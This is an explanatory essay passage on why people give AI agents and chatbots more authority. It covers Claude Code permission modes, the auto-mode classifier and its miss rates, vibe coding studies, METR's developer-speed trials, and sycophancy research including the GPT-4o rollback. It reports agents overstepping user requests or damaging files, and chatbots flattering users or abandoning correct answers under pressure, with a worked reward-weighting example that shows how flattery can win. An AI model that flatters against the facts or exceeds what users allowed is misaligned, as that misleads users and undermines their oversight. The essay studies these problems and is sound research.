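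The prompt normally shows the command itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that people without technical skills typically can't judge such commands. Programmers can be misled too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving that command means approving whatever is in the script.

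Users can change how often the agent asks by switching modes. These are the main ones in Anthropic's *Permission modes*:

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files, but little else |
| Accept edits | Also changes, moves and deletes files in the project folder |
| Plan | Investigates and writes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Almost anything, unless a second AI model blocks it |
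| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no check |

### How experienced users differ from new ones

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

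People with 750 sessions are unusual, though. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that keen may have turned off the prompts in their first week. If heavy users had always auto-approved 40% of their sessions and casual users 20%, the graph would slope upwards without anyone changing their behaviour. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time.

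A rise was also likely because everyone started with manual approval, and anyone who wanted a different setting had to choose more autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

### Commands approved and plans rejected

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had written their own rules to let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

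An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one command in a hundred should be refused, someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests many people are clicking by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, possibly because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands or because people were paying less attention.

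The contrast with plans is better evidence, since it shows users are willing to say no to the agent. But rejecting a plan differs somewhat from refusing a command, because the option reads "No, keep planning" and people can use it to ask for changes. Ruth, the caterer who loves planning menus, might send back three versions of a menu without thinking any of them was dangerous.

Users also keep more of the planning than the execution for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They may enjoy planning more than checking commands, find plans easier to read, or be the only ones who know what they want.

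### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch bad commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated check on the same commands.

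The testers stopped the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), and the check stopped it 937 times (89%). Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the other 110.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
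| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. People weren't much use as a backup because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They caught 15% of the commands the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this if people get used to approving. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, some of the drop comes from that difference rather than from habit.

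Habit formed during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, or not understood the command. Or they may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. A programmer working on her company's live database would have more reason to read the prompt.

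People did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. Of these 34, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

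Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so people had good reason to stay alert. The unwanted actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some people may have approved them because they liked the idea. The two catch rates therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the 13.6% rate reflects the setting as much as people's ability to supervise an agent.

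### Earned trust

Users might stop approving each step because experience has shown them that they can trust the agent. Anthropic has some evidence for this from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. No other part of the company's February data includes both measured reliability and supervision, although an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

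In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. If people were responding mainly to reliability, turn length should have jumped when better models came out, but it grew smoothly. Turn length is a rough measure of trust, since people may also have been setting the agent bigger tasks, and these extreme cases may not reflect how ordinary users behave.

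We'd also expect people who trust an agent for good reasons to supervise it more closely where mistakes matter more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of whom use Claude Code. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. For most kinds of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review *more* often than other developers did.

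Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve actions more freely run into more problems and learn about them that way.

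A user with good reason to trust an agent to fix bugs may still be wrong to trust it not to delete something important. The user can see whether it usually fixes the bug, but not how often it would make a destructive mistake. A long run of harmless commands doesn't rule out a rare disaster, just as Ruth's thirty clean drafts didn't rule out a bad reply.

### Habit

The surveys of technology adoption had to ask people how automatic their behaviour felt. With permission prompts, researchers can observe what people do, and some of it looks automatic. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

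Habit explains well why people approve prompts without reading them, but it explains less well why they turn the prompts off. A prompt is the cue for pressing "approve", just as a finished draft is Ruth's cue for pressing "send". Someone acting purely from habit would keep pressing "approve". To bypass permissions, a user has to start Claude Code with a special option or edit a settings file, which takes some thought, at least the first time. After that, starting every session with that option could become a habit too.

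### A shift from approving to monitoring

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving every step, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience, and it would also be a sensible way to work.

Some users clearly do this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But the rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced ones, is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic found that a typical instruction led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when they were an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if turns lengthen similarly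 with experience, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% ÷ 12).

People also interrupt the agent mostly for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic had its AI model classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five reasons it listed. In the independent survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command.

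If monitoring were replacing approval, we might expect developers who gave their agents more autonomy to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could reach. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities with 10 safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. They didn't test whether people who watched the output approved more prompts without reading them, so monitoring could still be part of the explanation. Monitoring is also limited because interrupting an agent doesn't restore a database it has already deleted.

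### The wish to work without interruptions

People may simply find the prompts annoying. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that reading them defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because every report was about damage, the reports can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to it.

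Anthropic's customers say much the same in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it run until 5 a.m. The point was that nobody had to be there, so this isn't a shift to monitoring. A manager at Garner Health said employees saw auto mode as "a weight off their shoulders".

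Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so the exceptions they make are more informative than their praise. Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, the Garner manager doesn't let it send messages to people on its own, and an engineer at Gusto checks every action that touches live infrastructure. These people dislike interruptions but accept them when a mistake would be serious or affect someone else. The students who used OpenClaw felt similarly about the email to their professor.

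Of the four explanations, this one best fits deliberate choices, such as bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again". Habit better fits the testers' decline over long sessions. Trust probably matters too, because few people would leave an agent running overnight if they expected it to wreck their work, but there is little evidence that people adjust their supervision to the agent's actual reliability.

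### Enjoyment went unmeasured

Anthropic didn't measure whether users enjoyed Claude Code. Relief at not having to click "approve" has more to do with saving effort than with having fun, and it's more a reaction to the prompts than to the agent. Someone could find Claude Code dull and still turn the prompts off.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The researchers didn't report how much these groups overlapped. Even if the two were unrelated, about 46% of developers (0.72 × 0.64) would be expected to be in both groups, so these figures aren't evidence of a link. It would be fairly easy to check for one in the survey data. Any analysis should also separate enjoyment of the agent from satisfaction with the job, because about a quarter of the developers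 said that agents made coding more enjoyable but reduced their satisfaction with the work.

### When automatic review became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or VS Code. Users can switch back to manual approval, and existing settings mostly stay in place, although some people who had chosen another mode are asked once whether to switch to auto.

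Other parts of the design also lead users towards auto mode. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When a user approves a plan, the first option is usually to carry it out in auto mode. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made its own version of auto mode the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Only about 7% of chats in Cursor's new mode interrupt the user.

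Auto mode, the new default, lets the agent do far more without asking if the user previously read every prompt. But a user who previously bypassed all checks gives the agent less authority by accepting auto mode, because a second model can block an action. Auto mode also ignores users' own rules that would allow any command.

Whether the change makes people safer depends on how reliable the check is. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But people chose their own mode, probably partly based on the task, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped. The independent *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous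 tasks.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval, but he notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The new default also makes later data harder to interpret. Before August, users who let the agent work without approval had usually taken some step to allow it. Now that auto mode is the default, a high share of sessions in it could mean that people like it, trust it or have never noticed the setting. Anthropic could measure the default's effect by randomly assigning new users to start in manual or auto mode. If, say, 80% of each group were still in their starting mode three months later, the default would explain far more about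 how much authority the agent had than users' feelings about it would.

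## Vibe coding and the METR trial of developers' speed

Developers who turn off Claude Code's permission prompts may still read the code once the agent has finished, but those who vibe code, at least in the term's original sense, don't read it at all. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a post on 2 February 2025, which Sarkar and Drosos (2025) quote in *Vibe coding*: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." (A diff shows which lines a change adds and deletes.) Karpathy pasted error messages back into the AI tool without comment, which usually fixed the problem.

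How risky this is depends on the program. Suppose Ruth, the caterer, asks an AI tool to build a booking form. She can see that the form takes bookings, but not whether it stores her customers' passwords safely.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, sorts the meanings of "vibe coding" it found in 239 sources into six groups. Some developers now use the term for work in which they still inspect and edit the code, so a study of "vibe coders" may include people who read all of their code.

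### Flow and the work of checking

In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues analysed 192,884 words from 46 Reddit discussions, 88 LinkedIn posts and 11 interviews. They put "flow and joy" at the centre of vibe coding. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity that is rewarding in itself. People are most likely to experience it when a task has clear goals, gives immediate feedback and stretches their skills without overwhelming them. Vibe coding seems well suited to flow, since a person can ask for a feature, see it on the screen soon afterwards and ask for the next one.

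An interviewee with 46 years of programming experience said that vibe coding "brings back the joy of programming". He enjoyed programming more because the AI took over the part he had grown tired of, which was sorting out software libraries that didn't work together.

In the researchers' theory, trust determines how much people hand over to the AI. People with less trust prefer "delegation", in which the AI writes code but they make the design decisions themselves. As trust grows, they move towards "co-creation", in which the AI also helps decide what to build and how. Co-creation gives the AI more authority than delegation, though it may sound more cautious. The founder of an AI company found giving up so many decisions "sort of intoxicating", because programmers normally have to decide everything.

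In the theory, trust leads people to give the tool authority, and giving it authority leads to enjoyment. That is nearly the reverse of the idea that people give a tool authority because they enjoy it. But enjoyment could also increase authority. Checking code interrupts flow, so someone who wants to stay in flow has a reason to stop reading the code even if she trusts it no more than before. People complained that reviewing AI-written code was tedious and exhausting, and some asked the AI to review its own work instead.

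Pimenova and colleagues didn't count how often each theme came up, measure anyone's enjoyment or test anyone's code, so their theory still needs testing. Their sample of popular and recent posts probably contains too many enthusiasts. Even so, many of the people in the sample set limits. They vibe coded weekend projects and tools for their own use, but some warned against vibe coding anything involving passwords or safety-critical systems. One had about five such tools running and said none was "remotely shippable".

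### Fast but flawed

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forums, articles and similar sources, and sorted them by what each described.

| Subject | Accounts | Share of accounts by theme |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for vibe coding | 140 | Speed 62%, accessibility 14%, learning 11%, curiosity or play 1% |
| What it was like | 132 | Instant success and flow 64%, struggling with prompts 13%, fun and creative satisfaction 8% |
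| Quality of the code | 114 | Fast but flawed 68%, fragile 19%, high quality 3% |
| Checking | 132 | Skipped 36%, manual tests or edits 29%, uncritical trust 18%, left to the AI 10% |

Most accounts of the experience were happy, but only one of the 140 accounts of motives gave curiosity or play as the reason. People may enjoy vibe coding without taking it up for fun, or they may think fun is too frivolous a reason to give in a blog post about work. The 64% in the category "instant success and flow" reflects both how pleasant the tool was to use and how well it seemed to perform, since someone whose app worked on the first attempt had good reason to be pleased.

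Enjoyment evidently didn't make everyone think the code was good. But each row of the table covers a separate set of accounts, so we can't tell whether the people who enjoyed the flow also skipped the checks.

The 36% is also a poor guide to how many vibe coders skip checks, because the researchers looked for accounts of code accepted with little testing or review. They excluded experienced developers who supervised the AI critically and skipped no checks. Given those rules, it is a little surprising that 29% of the accounts described manual tests or edits.

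For a later survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), the same researchers, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, questioned 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who vibe coded. The groups reported broadly similar experiences and had similar opinions of the code. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers.

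If the groups enjoyed vibe coding about equally, enjoyment can't explain much of the difference in how they checked. Skill is a more likely explanation. Ruth might not read the code for her booking form because she wouldn't understand it. Within each group, flow could still affect how carefully people check. For example, professionals might read less of the code during an absorbing session.

### Two seconds to accept a change

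Sarkar and Drosos watched people vibe code instead of asking them about it. They chose five of 35 YouTube and Twitch videos for close study. The five videos total about eight and a half hours and show programmers talking through their work on four projects.

These programmers checked changes without reading every line. They looked at how much of a diff was green (added) or red (deleted), picked out a few familiar names and comments, and ran the program. One accepted many changes within two seconds because he could tell at once that they were what he wanted. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a log wouldn't show whether he had looked at the changes or approved them by reflex.

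The programmers' trust changed with the results. One who asked for a complicated animation said, "It would feel a little bonkers if this actually works", and was delighted when it did. Another rejected suggestions that relied on functions that didn't exist. He said he liked to review changes because it "helps me remain in control to some extent", so he seems to have valued checking for its own sake as well as for catching errors.

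Accepting AI output that is close enough can cause trouble later. In a video outside the final five, a user building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, and the AI made a page that showed one date at a time. The user had wanted a range of dates but found the page satisfactory and moved on. When the user later asked for a range in another part of the app, the AI again fetched a single date, and the user blamed the earlier code.

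Sarkar and Drosos didn't measure how many errors the programmers missed. The programmers were all skilled and had an audience, which may have affected both their checking and their enthusiasm. One skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. Another refused to fix an error by hand because he wanted to follow Karpathy's description of vibe coding.

### The comparison with gambling

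Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, argues that this absorption can resemble a gambler's more than it resembles true flow. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. True flow requires a challenge that matches a person's skills, and clear signs of how well she is doing.
2. Gambling can absorb people without meeting either condition. A modern slot machine may take 20 cents, pay back 15 and play a celebratory sound. The player has lost 5 cents, but it feels like a win. Researchers call the absorption that gamblers experience "dark flow".
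3. Vibe coders may not learn for weeks or months whether their code is any good. In the meantime, a busy agent and a growing pile of code feel like progress, much as the sounds of the slot machine feel like winning.
4. Vibe coders also overestimate their control, because the AI offers them choices that lead to designs they wouldn't have chosen themselves.
5. They therefore keep going, and misjudge both their productivity and the quality of their work.

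Her main example is the software developer Armin Ronacher, who wrote that he "did not sleep" when he first got hooked on Claude. He spent two months building tools he felt great about, then found that he didn't use many of them, or that they didn't work as he had thought.

Pimenova and colleagues draw on the same theory of flow but think vibe coding does provide the necessary feedback. The disagreement is partly about what the feedback has to cover. Running an app soon shows whether a button works, but not whether the code is secure or will be easy to change next year. Thomas's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that don't show up when the program runs and for people who can't read code, and less convincing for a small tool that only has to work for a weekend.

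The analogy is also imperfect because a casino sets its slot machines so that players lose on average, whatever their skill. A coding agent can produce something valuable, and a user can improve her chances by testing the output. Thomas herself says that AI is useful and that her company uses it every day. Programmers lost sleep over side projects long before AI, so Ronacher's two months could have been ordinary enthusiasm for something new.

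To go beyond analogy, researchers would have to show that signs of progress, rather than actual progress, keep people going. They could give two groups the same agent but show only one group the code streaming past and a cheerful announcement at the end. The other group would get a plain list of what the agent had and hadn't tested. Thomas's argument would gain support if the first group worked longer, accepted more code unread and overrated the result. The researchers should also check how much of the code was still in use a few months later. To establish addiction, they would need to find people who had tried to cut down and failed, since long hours alone aren't enough.

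### Professionals who enjoy agents and keep control

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers at work and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6. Yet on average they felt they had to change the agent's code about half the time, and nobody said agents were suitable for working completely on their own.

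For some developers, being in control was part of the enjoyment. One disliked it when an agent kept "changing stuff without me actually understanding what's going on". The founder in the study by Pimenova and colleagues found a similar loss of control intoxicating.

The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent direct the work and didn't necessarily review its code, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. This fits the survey of 162 vibe coders, in which people with less skill also checked less, so people may check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake.

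People can enjoy using an agent without giving it free rein. But the survey can't rule out that enjoyment affects how much authority they give it, because Huang and colleagues recruited respondents through AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nearly everyone who replied liked agents, so there were few unhappy users for comparison. The researchers also didn't measure how reliable the agents were.

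### The 2025 trial

In all these studies, people described or showed how they worked, but nobody compared their impressions of the tool with a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made that comparison between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

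Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

The results are easiest to compare using a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

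| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. The margin of error on the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%.

The researchers couldn't just compare the average times, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. They corrected for this with the equation

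log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17, because e^0.17 is about 1.19. Without the correction, the slowdown would have been 34%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is hard to see because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

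Thomas cites this trial as evidence that people in "junk flow" can't judge their own productivity. But the developers already expected to save 24% of their time before they started, and the experts, who did none of the tasks, were even further off. Absorption can't explain an error made in advance. At most, it could help explain why, after many hours of use, the developers still believed AI had saved them time.

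The developers gave mixed reports about effort. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted slower work because it was easier, but developers may also have continued because they enjoyed Cursor or still believed it made them faster. The trial was designed to measure time, not enjoyment, so it can't separate these reasons.

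The developers gave the AI little authority. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. Although they overestimated how fast they worked with the tool, they kept checking its code, probably because their projects had strict standards and other developers usually reviewed their work.

### Speed and reliability

Speed and reliability are different things, but they were connected in this trial because the developers had to correct the AI's mistakes before reviewers would accept the code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and Becker and colleagues list low reliability among five likely causes of the slowdown. On a project without reviewers, developers might have spent no time on the same mistakes and left them in the finished program.

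For anyone relying on impressions of an AI tool, the developers' mistaken belief that it sped them up matters more than the slowdown. They were skilled and had used the tool for hours on work they knew well. People probably find it even harder to judge from experience how often a tool makes rare or hidden errors.

The slowdown is now a dated result, specific to early-2025 tools and large, mature projects. Even then, it didn't appear in every setting. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

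### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time these ten spent on tasks by 18%, and the new recruits' time by 4%. Both margins of error include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

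The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

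Holding back tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would cut the first to nine hours and the second to two. The measured saving will be 10% if she submits only the first task and 45% if she submits both.

One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The first remark is about enjoyment, while the second seems to be more about saved effort or habit. METR says developers were unwilling to work without AI mostly because they expected it to save them more time than before. Developers could refuse to work without AI for any of these reasons and still not give it more authority.

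METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning everyone fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but the developers who most dislike working without AI could still decline to take part.

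## Chatbots that please users at the cost of accuracy

In most of the cases so far, people may have liked a tool because it was good, so it's hard to tell whether they were responding to their enjoyment of it or to its quality. The two are easier to separate when a chatbot pleases people by telling them things that are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when the facts don't warrant it.

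### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea, and people reported that it even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

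In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that feedback entered training. OpenAI has a model write answers to many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

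A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose Ruth asks whether £20 a head is a good price for a wedding. An honest reply would be that she'll lose money, and a flattering one would be praise for her generosity. On the main signal, the honest reply scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. On user ratings, they score 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

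Honest reply = 0.8 − 0.2w

Flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins as soon as w exceeds 0.4, even though the honest one still does better on the main signal.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally showed good results, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

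OpenAI released a worse model partly because people liked it, but the cause of the model's flattery is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not compare the model with one trained without the thumbs-up signal. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspects that those changes contributed to the flattery.

### Advice that takes the user's side

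In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after disapproval, on scales of about seven points.

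| Outcome | Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
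| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The questions about competence covered whether the adviser was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. People who had received approval rated it higher on these too, although taking someone's side is no evidence of being meticulous. Approval also affected the letters people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

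In the first experiment, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality or whether they would ask again. People seem to have liked being told they were right, rather than the friendly tone. In the second experiment, people thought less of a reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

The main weakness of the live-chat experiment is that it compared a chatbot instructed to approve of whatever the user had done with one instructed to disapprove. A 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, shows that one had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite. A user who had done nothing wrong would have good reason to trust the disapproving chatbot less. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so we can't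 say which chatbot was more accurate about them.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

A later study included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone.

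People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also intended more strongly to act on its advice. Because the other chatbot was neutral, not critical, a dislike of criticism can't explain these results. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. The other measures stayed flat or fell slightly.

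In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one tended to say that its advice was the most objective.

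### Less accurate and better liked

None of these experiments measured how often the chatbot was right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and approval, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

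On a test of common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version had 81.9% of its answers correct, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 55% on general knowledge questions without this pressure. The instructions changed whether the model kept a correct answer when challenged but had little effect on its general knowledge.

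Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. The default may already have been about as agreeable as people wanted, since it sided with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time on three other tests.

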